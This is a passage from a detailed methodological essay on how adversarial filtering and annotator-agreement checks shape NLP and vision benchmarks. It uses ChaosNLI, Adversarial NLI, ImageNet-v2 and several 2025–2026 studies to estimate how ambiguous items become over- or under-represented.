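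This also affects how reliable the gold labels are. In ChaosNLI, 100 annotators overturned 32% of the gold labels on three-to-two MultiNLI items. If the same rate holds for the three-to-two items that survived the filter, a larger group would overturn at least 11% of the filtered test's labels, compared with about 5% in the full set. The real figure is probably higher, because AFLite tends to keep items whose gold label the classifiers did not predict.

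### What filtering does to comparisons between models

On the full MultiNLI validation set, most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with DeBERTa-large, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. SNLI scores fell similarly sharply. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA scores changed less, and most models stayed well above chance even with the strongest adversaries. Phang and colleagues suggest that these tasks were harder for the models to begin with, so the small classifiers would have had more trouble identifying the easy items.

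The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to the next. On SNLI and MultiNLI, strong adversaries scrambled it badly. On the two multiple-choice datasets, better models still tended to score higher, but the exact order varied. When every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few items can move a model up or down several places, and annotators barely reached a majority on many of those items.

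Rankings can also change without any noise. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) expresses a model's overall score as its accuracy at each level of difficulty, weighted by how common that level is. Suppose model A gets 95% of easy items and 40% of hard ones right, while model B gets 90% and 50%. A leads by 84% to 82% on a test with 80% easy items, but B leads by 58% to 51% when only 20% are easy. Each ranking is correct for that test's mix of items.

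If the selected items are a representative sample of each difficulty level, the original score can be recovered by restoring each level's original weight. A filter built around one adversary is unlikely to meet this condition, because it selects the hard items that this particular model gets wrong. Ambiguity can also be mistaken for difficulty. When no direct measure of difficulty exists, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend using the average error of many models, which makes an evenly split item look very hard.

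Phang and colleagues found clear evidence that the choice of adversary affects how models rank. When they filtered a dataset with one model and then tested a separately trained model built from the same base, the tested model typically fell several places in the ranking. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall, and no model rose. The datasets that people wrote against a live model show signs of the same effect. RoBERTa-large, the adversary in the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored around chance. Phang and colleagues draw only tentative conclusions from these datasets because they involve so few adversaries.

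Contested items could produce part of this penalty. If the parachute item survives because one model's representations lead to "neutral", a second model built from the same base will probably also answer "neutral" and be marked wrong. A model from a different base might choose "entailment" and gain the point, but that would not be evidence that it understands the sentences better. Comparing the penalty on high-agreement and low-agreement items would show how much of it comes from real shared weaknesses.

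### Hard, ambiguous or mislabeled

Phang and colleagues point out that annotators may disagree on an item because it is difficult and careless people get it wrong, because it is ambiguous, or because someone mislabeled it. They do not claim that the surviving items are ambiguous, and five labels cannot show which explanation applies to a single item.

In ChaosNLI, SNLI items with three-to-two label splits had an average entropy more than twice that of the unanimous ones, even though the annotators had passed screening tests and faced regular checks. Carelessness and isolated labeling mistakes therefore explain only part of the low agreement. But a hard item with one correct answer can also divide 100 people if many of them make the same mistake, so ChaosNLI does not show how many of the contested items are truly ambiguous.

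Phang and colleagues also see a use for low-agreement items. They suggest collecting more labels for them and testing whether models can predict the distribution of labels, which could be a more demanding test than accuracy on majority labels. They object to scoring these items against a single label. In a later summary under the same title, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) write more bluntly that comparisons between models end up depending on "the examples that are most contentious for humans". They also add a third way of making tests harder, an algorithm called TextFooler that rewrites existing items, but report low agreement only for AFLite.

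Filtering with a varied group of adversaries might spread the penalty more fairly across models. Phang and colleagues expect that it would still keep contested items, since filtering with each adversary they tried did so. Nie, Zhou and Bansal also found that their models' shared mistakes were on items with a lot of human disagreement. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* calculates that the errors of 32 newer language models overlap so much that the models provide only about two independent votes on ChaosNLI's three tasks. Adding more models to a filter may therefore add little variety.

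### Generated images

Evidence from images is weaker. In *Defuse*, Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021) looked for errors in image classifiers using a generative model that compresses each image into a short code and turns codes back into images. They slightly altered the codes of training images, kept the resulting images when the classifier's answer differed from the original label, and grouped similar ones. For handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographed house numbers (SVHN), five workers labeled each of ten images from every group. If more than half of the labels contradicted the classifier, the group counted as a region of model error.

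In the MNIST error regions, an average of 78.9% of workers chose the most popular label, compared with 87.2% in the other groups. For SVHN, the figures were 66.6% and 83.2%. Slack and colleagues call agreement in the error regions "slightly lower" and conclude that the images there tend to be more ambiguous.

Both gaps run in the same direction as the text results, but the samples are small. The MNIST gap is about 1.3 times its standard error and the SVHN gap about 1.8 times, so chance could explain either. The comparison also leaves out unaltered photographs, where agreement might be higher than in either kind of group. Both kinds came from the same search for surprising answers, and the groups that did not count as errors are those where the workers mostly agreed with the classifier.

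### Recent language models

The models in ChaosNLI and in Phang and colleagues' study are now old, and Madaan and colleagues found that larger models have since come closer to people's label distributions. But better models still make more of their errors on contested items.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labeled its comments as sexist or not, and all three agreed on 66% of comments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller Arabic models that the researchers fine-tuned mislabeled 30–45% of contested comments and 9–23% of unanimous ones. The difference was statistically clear for all three models on every test set. Contested comments made up 31% of the combined test set and would account for about half of the errors if the error rates were in the middle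 of those ranges.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain the annotators' disagreement. They labeled 98% of hidden test comments correctly, and when they saw a comment again, they gave it the same label 93% of the time. They seem to have had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. One Moroccan annotator labeled 33% of comments sexist, and another labeled 55%.

GPT-5.6 Terra and the fine-tuned models erred in opposite directions. When only one of the three annotators had called a comment sexist, GPT-5.6 Terra called it sexist 51–59% of the time. The fine-tuned models had their highest error rates on comments that two annotators had called sexist, missing 31–56% of them. Among contested comments, a search for GPT-5.6 Terra's errors would therefore collect mainly comments labeled "not sexist", while a search for a fine-tuned model's errors would collect more labeled "sexist". The direction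 of the label skew described earlier depends here on which model is the adversary.

The gap between contested and unanimous comments was smaller for four other language models built for Arabic, and on the Egyptian comments it disappeared or reversed. These models called so many harmless comments sexist that many of their errors were on comments no annotator had called sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra also made clear mistakes of this kind, which a disagreement search is supposed to find. The researchers examined 35 comments giving religious or modesty advice that only this model had wrongly flagged, and all three annotators had agreed that 23 of them were not sexist.

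Bazaid and Zubiaga used the same three labels to identify contested comments and to set the gold label, so some of the gap is built into the method. A two-to-one majority is less reliable than a unanimous vote, so a good model will disagree with it more often. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, partly avoid this problem. They labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies themselves and had 13 language models label the same texts. They then judged each model against one of the three human coders and used the other two to decide whether a text was clear or ambiguous.

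In the seven studies where the coders were more consistent, the models agreed with the third coder on about 89% of texts where the other two agreed and about 66% of texts where they did not. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%. These gaps probably understate the effect. When a label has two options and the third coder is the one outvoted, the text looks clear because the other two agree, and a model that sides with them counts as disagreeing. The models also disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that divided the coders as on texts that did not.

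Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether unclear instructions were causing the disagreement. For one study with low agreement, they wrote more explicit rules and labeled the same texts again. Agreement between the coders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. It may have helped that the coders had written the new rules and already seen the texts, but most recent models also agreed more with the coders, so the rules themselves probably made a difference. Under the original instructions, a search for model errors on this task would have collected many items that were contested only because the instructions were unclear.

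Training models to reason may not help with contested items. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) finds that models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers are worse at predicting disagreement where people vary most. They predict the majority label better than the proportions.

However, contested items do not always make up most of a model's errors. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed every answer marked wrong for two OpenAI models on one dataset. The annotators were at fault in 10 of 35 cases for o3-mini (29%) and in 13 of 31 for GPT-4o (42%), so most of the errors were real. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three researchers checked 127 questions that vision-language models had answered wrongly. By majority vote, they judged 84% to be genuine model errors and 16% to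 have bad or ambiguous annotations. They had oversampled questions that an automatic judge had flagged as badly annotated, so the share of bad or ambiguous annotations in an ordinary sample is probably below 16%.

These shares are far lower than in Guo, where 66% of the photograph questions that six models had failed had disputed answers. As in the counted example, the share depends on how many clear mistakes remain, and requiring six models to fail leaves fewer of them.

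## How requiring agreement removes ambiguous items

When a search for model errors returns many contested items, a common remedy is to have several more people label each item and keep only those on which they agree. *SQuARe* (2023), a dataset of sensitive questions and acceptable responses, for example, sought more difficult data by selecting the responses that most confused its classifier. Annotators often disagreed about these responses too, so *SQuARe* kept only those that every annotator had labeled the same way. This made the data harder for the model but not for people.

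*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) says the simplest way for a benchmark to handle ambiguous items is to discard them, as it would mislabeled ones. It adds that a test can sometimes still cover ambiguous language. For example, a multiple-choice question can offer one debatably correct answer and several plainly wrong ones, and a sound model should pick the debatable one. A benchmark can also keep ambiguous items without giving them a single label, but this takes many more judgments per item. An agreement filter is cheaper than rewriting items or collecting extra judgments, but it removes the items people disagree about.

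### The chance that everyone agrees

Suppose an item has two possible labels, and a share p of all annotators would choose the more popular one. If k annotators label the item independently, they all choose the popular label with probability p^k and all choose the other with probability (1 − p)^k. So

chance of unanimity = p^k + (1 − p)^k

The table gives this chance for three and five annotators, and the chance of passing a looser rule that lets one of the five dissent.

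| Split among all annotators | Three of three agree | At least four of five agree | Five of five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 25% | 38% | 6% |
| 70 to 30 | 37% | 56% | 17% |
| 90 to 10 | 73% | 92% | 59% |

In the earlier pool of 900 clear items and 100 evenly split ones, 10% of the items were ambiguous. If annotators never made mistakes on clear items, requiring three to agree would leave 25 ambiguous items, or 2.7% of the remaining dataset. Requiring five to agree would leave about six, or 0.7%. It would also remove about 41% of less ambiguous items, where annotators split 90 to 10.

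A rule that requires only a majority is a much weaker filter. With two labels, five votes always produce a majority, so the rule removes nothing. With three labels, as in NLI, it removes only the items on which no label gets three votes.

In *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a benchmark about the changing intentions of online shoppers, three annotators answered 14,000 questions in each of four tasks, and the builders converted the answers to two options. All three annotators agreed on 57%, 35%, 62% and 72% of the questions in the four tasks, so a unanimity rule would remove between 28% and 65% of the questions, depending on the task. In the task with the least agreement, two annotators gave different answers 44% of the time on average, close to the 50% that coin flips would produce.

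The builders used majority votes and kept all the questions. If they had required unanimity, the task with the most disagreement would have shrunk from a quarter of the benchmark to 15%, and the task with the least would have grown to 32%. An agreement filter can therefore unintentionally change which skills a benchmark mostly measures.

### Clear items that disappear

Annotators sometimes get clear items wrong too. ChaosNLI's annotators got about 92% of their test items right. If five people are that accurate and make mistakes independently, all of them choose the right label on 0.92⁵, or 66%, of clear items. In the pool of 1,000, requiring all five to agree would keep only about 590 of the 900 clear items. Allowing one dissenter would keep about 850 of them, but also 38 of the 100 evenly split items.

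The filter also removes almost all accidental label errors. Three of these annotators would all mislabel the same two-label item about five times in 10,000, and five would all do so about three times in a million. If a dataset builder is mainly worried about careless labeling, losing a third of the clear items may be acceptable.

But some clear items draw more mistakes than others. Suppose that 70% of annotators knew the idiom in the Adversarial NLI item about the murdered journalist, and the rest chose neutral. Five annotators would all give the right answer only 17% of the time. An ambiguous item that splits people 70 to 30 has practically the same chance of passing, so counting votes alone can't distinguish it from the clear item.

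Requiring agreement removes both the ambiguous items and the hard items that dataset builders were looking for. Asking annotators to review one another's reasons, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, could keep some of the hard items, but it takes far more work.

### Contested items that pass

An evenly split item still passes a check that requires three people to agree a quarter of the time, and its votes then match those of a clear item. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, compare this to two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one in 1,024 of the fair coins will land heads every time. Those ten flips don't distinguish it from a rigged coin, but another ten probably would.

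The share of ambiguous items among those that pass an agreement check depends on how many were collected in the first place. With 900 clear items and 100 evenly split ones, 2.7% of the items that pass a three-person check are ambiguous, compared with 20% when there are 500 of each. A search for disagreement that collects many ambiguous items therefore also makes the later check less reliable.

Engstrom and colleagues tried to explain a puzzle about ImageNet. Its builders collected images from search engines and showed them to online workers, who picked out those that matched a class such as "throne". The builders kept only images with a high selection frequency, which is the share of workers who pick an image. This removed images with low frequencies, which may be confusing or may not show the object at all.

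In 2019, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, by a similar procedure. They had about ten workers judge each candidate image from the photo site Flickr and matched the selection frequencies of the new images to those of the originals. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that range. Image classifiers still scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set than on the original.

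Engstrom and colleagues attribute most of the drop to noise in the votes. If most Flickr candidates are mediocre, one that eight of ten workers picked is more likely to be a mediocre image with a lucky vote than an excellent image with an unlucky one. An original ImageNet image with eight votes is more likely to be better than its votes suggest, because it had already passed a quality check. Matching images by votes therefore pairs weaker new images with stronger old ones.

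They work this out in a simple model. The true selection frequencies of the candidates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The target distribution, which stands for the original ImageNet, has α + 1 in place of α and so contains more high frequencies. If n workers judge each image, the matched dataset is a mixture:

n/(n + α + β) × target + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × candidate pool

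With α = β = 2, the average selection frequency is 0.5 in the unfiltered candidate pool and 0.6 in the target distribution. With ten votes per image, the resulting dataset is a mixture of 71% (10/14) target distribution and 29% (4/14) unfiltered pool, so its average selection frequency is 0.57.

In this example, the matching accepts an image with probability proportional to 2 plus the number of workers who picked it. An image with true frequency s gets 10s votes on average, so its average weight is 2 + 10s. The 10s term weights each image in proportion to s, which is correct, but the 2 adds the same weight to every candidate, however poor. Across the pool, 10s averages 5, so the constant makes up 2/7 of the total weight, which is the 29%. This unfiltered share would be 44% with five workers per image and 9% with 40.

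The problem remains even when unanimity is required. If all ten workers pick an image from this pool, an eleventh will still reject it 14% of the time on average. After five unanimous votes, a sixth worker will reject it 22% of the time, though the dataset would show perfect agreement in both cases.

To check the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image in ImageNet-v2 and in a sample of the originals, mixed in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Recht's team had measured 71% for the originals and 73% for the new images, so the new set went from two points higher to 4.5 points lower.

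Both averages rose, which Engstrom and colleagues attribute mainly to better worker screening and other changes in the setup. They doubt that these changes affected the gap, since workers did not know which dataset an image came from. They also found the bias in the original votes. When they matched images using five votes instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points. When they chose images using five votes and checked them against held-out votes, the first five overestimated the selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

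They then estimated how well classifiers would have done if the matching had worked. The average accuracy drop had been 11.7 points. Reweighting the new images by the 40 fresh votes reduced it to 5.7, but even 40 votes are noisy. A standard correction for that noise reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a fuller model of the voting reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. By the last estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points came from overrating images on the basis of ten votes.

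That estimate depends on the curves they fitted, though changing the number of curves made little difference. They did not model differences in how many images each worker picks, which they think may explain more of the gap. An image can have a low selection frequency because its label is wrong or because it is ambiguous, so the 8 points do not measure ambiguity alone. The study does show that the votes used to select items overstate how much people agree on them, so a dataset builder needs new votes to measure that agreement.

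Annotators can also agree because they are alike. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite research showing that people's beliefs and identities affect what they consider offensive. Five annotators with similar backgrounds may all call a comment harmless when a more varied group would disagree, and the comment then enters the dataset as a clear case. The unanimity formula applies to a larger population only if the annotators are a random sample of it.

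### More uniform examples

Selecting by agreement can also make a dataset less varied. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) recreated ImageNet by choosing images by their accompanying text alone. They started from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images with text. For each ImageNet class, they kept images whose text contained the class name and closely matched the class definition. The second condition keeps images with text about the Puma brand, for example, out of the cougar class. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 880,000 images in 918 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

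Most of the more accurate classifiers trained on ImageNet scored about 10 points lower on LAIONet. The LAIONet images did not seem harder to recognize. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, classified 66.5% of them correctly, compared with 56.9% for ImageNet. It may have had an advantage, though, because Shirali and Hardt also used it to match the texts.

Shirali and Hardt used CLIP to measure how similar the images in each class were, and found that LAIONet was significantly more varied than ImageNet in almost two-thirds of classes. The classifiers also did worse in those classes.

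The most direct evidence about agreement comes from three versions of ImageNet-v2, with average selection frequencies of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. In the versions with higher frequencies, the images within each class were more alike and the dataset was more similar to the original ImageNet. The version with the lowest frequency was about as varied as LAIONet. Recht and colleagues designed the versions to differ in selection frequency, so other differences between Flickr and the wider web are less likely to explain this pattern.

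Shirali and Hardt's explanation is that a caption contains much less information than an image. If someone chooses a picture by the word "throne" in its caption, the choice cannot favor a particular angle or background unless the caption mentions it. Workers who see the whole picture can pass over a throne because it is half hidden or looks unusual. Shirali and Hardt recommend choosing candidates by a short description instead of the full item.

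As a further test, they searched LAION for images with captions similar to those recovered for about a third of ImageNet's images. In almost 70% of classes, the LAION images were more varied than ImageNet's, so the captions alone do not explain ImageNet's uniformity. However, the recovered captions may be incomplete, and the search engines used to build ImageNet may also have favored typical pictures. LAIONet isn't completely free of selection by image either, because LAION's builders had used CLIP to remove images that fit their text poorly.

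Anyone who looks carefully may recognize the throne in an unusual picture, so the picture is not necessarily ambiguous. But some workers will fail to recognize it, and a strict agreement rule will then remove the picture. The same might happen to unusual sentences, although Shirali and Hardt studied only images.

### Language models as validators

Some dataset builders now use language models for the agreement check, which is much cheaper than hiring people. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that estimate how likely each claim in a model's answer is to be wrong. Four small language models answered factual questions in English, French, Spanish and German, and an algorithm split the answers into short claims. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then each marked every claim correct or incorrect, using a Wikipedia page.

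An answer stayed in the benchmark only if the two models agreed on all of its claims. This rule removed 1,568 of 6,448 answers, or 24%. These answers and seven others with technical faults contained 39% of all the claims.

The filter seems to have removed ambiguous claims, as intended. Before filtering, two people who labeled a random sample of answers had a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.797. On a sample of the remaining answers, it was 0.922. The samples contained different answers, so some of the increase could be chance. An early version of the benchmark had a third label for ambiguous or irrelevant claims, but Dentan and colleagues dropped it because it caused most of the disagreements between annotators, and they describe the filter as its replacement.

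The filter also removed longer answers more often. Going by the benchmark's totals, the removed answers had about 8.5 claims each, twice the average of 4.26 for the answers kept. The paper gives 5.30 for the removed answers, but that is the average for all answers before filtering. Longer answers give the two models more chances to disagree, and disagreement on one claim removes the whole answer, including the undisputed claims. If the models disagreed on 5% of claims at random, an answer with four claims would have an 81% chance of being kept, and one with nine claims would have a 63% chance.

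Dentan and colleagues wanted to keep ambiguous claims and unreliable labels from biasing the evaluation. That is reasonable, because if a claim has no settled answer, no one can tell whether a method was right to doubt it. But the benchmark has fewer long answers and arguable claims than the models produced, and people who use these methods will get both.

Ambiguous items can also pass when the required agreement is between models. *Surfacing the Unsaid* (2026) presents a benchmark of emotional stance in Chinese texts and accepts some of its labels because two models agreed on them. Experts audited a sample of these labels and found 92.0% acceptable. Most of the errors were in highly ambiguous cases, especially strong sarcasm and reversals of stance. Two models may misread a text in the same way, so their agreement can be weaker evidence that an item is clear than agreement between two people.

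In another case, filtering improved the labels without noticeably favoring items that people were surer about. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, generated pairs of customer-service conversations by instructing an AI agent to do better in one than in the other, for example by being friendlier, and labeled that conversation as the better one. Two small language models then compared the conversations, and the researchers kept a pair only if both models agreed with the label.

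Six people judged 150 of the unfiltered pairs, with three people judging each pair, and rated their confidence from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain). Average confidence barely changed, from 1.49 on all 150 pairs to 1.51 on the 104 that the filter kept. Chance-corrected agreement between the annotators rose only slightly, from 0.350 to 0.383. The share of labels that matched the human majority rose much more, from 73.3% to 84.6%.

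This probably happened because the filter compared the models' choices with an intended label. If the agent ignored its instructions and did better in the conversation meant to be worse, the pair was clear but mislabeled. Most of the rejected pairs seem to have been mislabeled this way. The first model to check the pairs rejected 36, and the human majority agreed with the intended label on only 14 of those. People were just as confident about those 36 as about the rest.

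The filter did pass pairs with obvious differences more often. It passed 72.4% of pairs generated from instructions for one good and one bad conversation, compared with 52.5% when the instructions were for a bad and an acceptable one. Chang and colleagues made up some of the difference by generating new conversations for rejected cases up to two more times. Confidence is also an imperfect guide to ambiguity, and a sample of 150 pairs could easily miss a moderate loss of ambiguous cases.

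*ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) presents a short scenario and four proverbs, in Arabic, Amharic or Japanese, and asks which proverb fits best. Three language models rated each item from 1 to 5 on three criteria, including how natural the scenario sounded. The researchers flagged an item if its average on any criterion was below 3 or if the models' ratings differed by more than 2 points, but they chose not to delete the flagged items.

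This flagged 37.6% of the Amharic test items, but Haj Ahmed and Grissom kept them to preserve the size of the test and avoid selection bias. Many of the flags were probably due more to the models' weak Amharic than to the items. For 7.7% of all the Amharic items, none of the three models produced a usable rating. Deleting every flagged item would have biased the test toward Amharic that these models could handle.

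Haj Ahmed and Grissom also rescored the five best models without the flagged items, and no score changed by more than 1.3 points. This is only weak evidence that the flagged items were harmless. Only 56 of the 1,222 Arabic test items were flagged, and none of the Japanese ones were. Many Amharic items were flagged, but the best model scored 41.3% in Amharic and guessing would score 25%, so most models were too close to chance for the choice of items to make much difference. The flagged items are still in the benchmark, so other researchers can repeat the comparison with models that perform better in Amharic.

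## The two steps together in Adversarial NLI

Adversarial NLI combines the search for model errors with the check by other people, and Nie and colleagues published enough figures to estimate what each step did. They collected the data in three rounds, each against a stronger model. The first round used BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The later rounds used a set of RoBERTa models that had also trained on data from the earlier rounds, and one model picked at random answered each attempt. The texts came from Wikipedia in the first two rounds, and the third round added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to guides.

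### From target label to gold label

One text from the second round defines melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, as opposed to ranged weapons. The writer's target label was contradiction. The instructions defined contradiction as "definitely incorrect" given the text, entailment as "definitely correct", and neutral as neither. The writer submitted "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The model labeled it entailment, which ended the writer's task, and the writer added a short explanation that melee weapons are not good at range.

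Two validators then labeled the pair. One chose contradiction and the other neutral, perhaps because the definition does not rule out throwing a spear. A third validator broke the tie in favor of contradiction, and the item entered the development set, which researchers use to compare models before a final test.

If the model had answered contradiction, the item would have gone into the training set unchecked, and the writer would have tried again. If the third validator had chosen neutral, the two neutral votes would have overruled the writer, and the item would also have gone into the training set. If that validator had chosen entailment, no two validators would have agreed, and Nie and colleagues would have discarded the item.

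The development and test sets therefore contain only model errors that validators confirmed. Other confirmed errors went into the training set. In the test set, Nie and colleagues also balanced the three labels and included items by writers whose work never appears in training.

### How many claimed errors validators confirmed

A writer claims a model error whenever the model's answer differs from the target label. The first three columns below are percentages of all examples in a round, and the last is the share of claimed errors that validators confirmed.

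| | Claimed errors | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Share of claims confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 11.4% | 62% |
| Round 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 8.5% | 49% |
| Round 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 8.9% | 49% |
| Round 3, Wikipedia texts only | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.9% | 47% |

Between the first two rounds, confirmed errors fell by more than half, but unconfirmed claims fell by only a quarter. This matches the 1,000-item pool, where improving the model mainly removed clear mistakes. The share of claims that were confirmed had already dropped in the second round, when all the texts still came from Wikipedia, and it was lowest on the Wikipedia texts of the third round, so the new genres cannot explain the drop.

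Writers' own mistakes are a better alternative explanation. If a writer submits a hypothesis that does not fit its target label, a good model will give a different label, and the writer will seem to have fooled it. A stronger model does not make writers more careful, so as models improve, these mistakes would also make up a growing share of the examples that seem to fool the model. Writers may also have made more mistakes after the limit on attempts rose from five to ten.

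Some of the unconfirmed claims must come from writers' mistakes or from readings that only a minority shares, because evenly split items cannot account for all of them. Validators confirm about half of the claims on evenly split items. If these items produced all of the second round's 8.5% unconfirmed claims, they would also produce about 8.5% confirmed ones, which is more than the confirmed total of 8.1%. Validators confirm minority readings less often. For example, if 30% of people would choose the writer's label and the rest would choose one other label, validators confirm the writer's label about 22% of the time.

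### When ambiguous items end up over-represented

Suppose a share *a* of the items in a pool are ambiguous, and each has a chance *q* of passing both steps. The model gets a share *e* of the clear items wrong, and for now people never make mistakes on clear items, so every clear model error passes the check. Then

ambiguous share of the final dataset = qa / [qa + e(1 − a)]

Together, the two steps multiply the number of ambiguous items by *q* and the number of clear items by *e*. Ambiguous items are therefore over-represented exactly when *q* is greater than *e*, however many the pool contained.

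For an item that splits people evenly between two labels, the writer's label differs from the model's answer half the time. Under Adversarial NLI's rule, the first two validators then both agree with the writer a quarter of the time. Half the time they disagree with each other, and the third validator agrees with the writer in half of those cases. The chance of confirmation is therefore 50%, so *q* is 25%. If the rule required unanimous agreement with the writer, *q* would be 12.5% with two validators and 1.6% with five.

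The next table applies these rules to the earlier pool, in which 10% of items were ambiguous.

| Check after the search | *q* | Final ambiguous share if *e* = 10% | Final ambiguous share if *e* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 74% |
| Adversarial NLI's rule | 25% | 22% | 58% |
| Two of two agree with the writer | 12.5% | 12% | 41% |
| Five of five agree with the writer | 1.6% | 2% | 8% |

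When the model has a 10% error rate, two unanimous validators almost restore the original share of ambiguous items, and five remove most of them. When the error rate is 2%, two validators leave four times too many ambiguous items. Each additional unanimous validator halves *q*, so to keep the ambiguous share steady, a dataset builder needs roughly one more validator each time the model's error rate halves.

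The table assumes that validators never get clear items wrong. At the 92% accuracy used earlier, the share in the bottom right cell would rise from 8% to about 12%, so even five validators would leave slightly too many ambiguous items.

Adversarial NLI's second and third validators reduce accidental errors. A single validator with 92% accuracy would approve a wrong label on a clear two-label item 8% of the time, while the rule with up to three validators would approve it about 2% of the time. The rule would also keep 98% of the clear model errors, compared with 92% for one validator. The extra validators don't filter out more of the evenly split items, because the rule confirms half of them, as a single validator would.

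*q* is lower when the split is uneven. If an item splits people 70 to 30 and the model gives the majority answer, the writer and two validators must all hold the minority view, so *q* is 6.5%. Such items would be under-represented against the 10% model and over-represented against the 2% model.

Other checks differ in how many ambiguous items they let through. Dynabench aims to find items that another person will not misclassify, so at least one person must confirm each item. A single validator gives a *q* of 25%. A more lenient check, which accepts a question if any of three people gives the intended answer, would confirm 87.5% of evenly split items and give a *q* of 44%. If experts settle every disagreement and the builder discards nothing, every ambiguous item the search finds stays in the dataset with the label the experts choose.

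### The expected effect in each round

The confirmed error rate in each round of Adversarial NLI counts both clear errors and ambiguous items that passed the check. It therefore corresponds to the denominator of the formula above, and

ambiguous share of confirmed errors = qa / confirmed error rate

With *q* at 25%, evenly split items should be over-represented among the confirmed errors in every round, since the confirmed error rate was never above 18.3%. Their share of confirmed errors should be 1.4 times their share of submissions in the first round, 3.1 times in the second and 2.9 times in the third. If 10% of submissions in each round were evenly split, they would make up 14%, 31% and 29% of the confirmed errors. The real share may have been much lower than 10%, since writers earned a bonus only for confirmed errors.

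### What the experts counted

Direct counts of ambiguous items are much lower. Nie and colleagues had an expert examine 500 development items from each round and flag any that seemed ambiguous or had a debatable label. The expert flagged 4% in the first round and 3% in each of the others.

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2022), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, extended this work to all 3,200 development items. One main expert spent several hundred hours tagging the kinds of reasoning each item required. The expert also tagged items as ambiguous when several labels seemed appropriate, and used a separate tag for items whose gold label they rejected. Williams and colleagues report that these items were rare, at about 3–5%. In a 2020 version of the paper, about 3% of items had the ambiguity tag.

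Items that split people evenly can be over-sampled and still be rare. If they made up 4% of the second round's confirmed errors, the factor of 3.1 implies that they made up only about 1.3% of submissions. Such a small share of submissions would fit Li and Michael's suggestion that writers look for sure mistakes.

The experts may also have missed ambiguous items. A second expert re-tagged 300 items, and one of the two used the ambiguity tag 16 times and the other 8 times. They agreed on whether to use it for 93.9% of the items, so they disagreed on about 18. Only about three items therefore got the tag from both experts, and about 21, or 7%, got it from at least one.

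Williams and colleagues explain that disagreements over such flaws usually mean that one annotator noticed a problem and the other did not. If so, both probably missed some. The basic formula ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping gives 16 × 8 / 3, or about 43 ambiguous items out of 300 (14%). This estimate is very rough, because it would rise to 21% if both experts had flagged two of the same items instead of three, and fall to 11% if they had shared four. It would also be too high if some flagged items were actually clear, and too low if both experts tended to notice the same obvious cases.

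A published example from the third round shows how a second reading can go unnoticed. In the story, a man named Greg "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing", and the hypothesis says that he gave some of it. The model answered entailment, which is correct in formal logic because "all" implies "some". In ordinary conversation, "some" suggests "not all", so the writer chose contradiction, and both validators agreed. The expert tagged this as an inference from what "some" usually suggests, and the listed tags include no quality flag.

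Dates cause a similar problem. Williams and colleagues illustrate their ambiguity tag with a 2012 film about Henry V and the hypothesis that it "is 7 years old this year", which is true or false depending on when someone reads it. In another item, the hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders*, the title of a 1978 film and its 2004 remake, "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The writer and both validators chose entailment, which was right in 2019 but is wrong now. The item's listed tags do not include ambiguity.

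The experts also knew the gold label, since one of their tasks was to say whether they disagreed with it. Knowing the intended answer may make it harder to think of another one.

Another of their tags marks debatable items, which involve matters of opinion or relative words such as "big". Its share rose from 3.1% in the first round to 6.5% in the second and 10.8% in the third. In one example, the text calls *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* a "comic science fiction film", and the hypothesis is that it is humorous. The gold label is neutral, but the model's answer, entailment, also seems reasonable. In the 2020 version, debatable items were the hardest reasoning category for the third-round adversary.

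Williams and colleagues attribute part of the increase in debatable items to the new genres, though the share had already doubled while all the texts came from Wikipedia. Between the first and third rounds, items involving negation also became almost three times as common, and the share involving numbers halved. The writers may therefore just have been moving away from what the models had learned, rather than turning to debatable items in particular. Many debatable items still have a clear label, because people can agree that a text leaves a matter of opinion open.

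### What the validators' votes show

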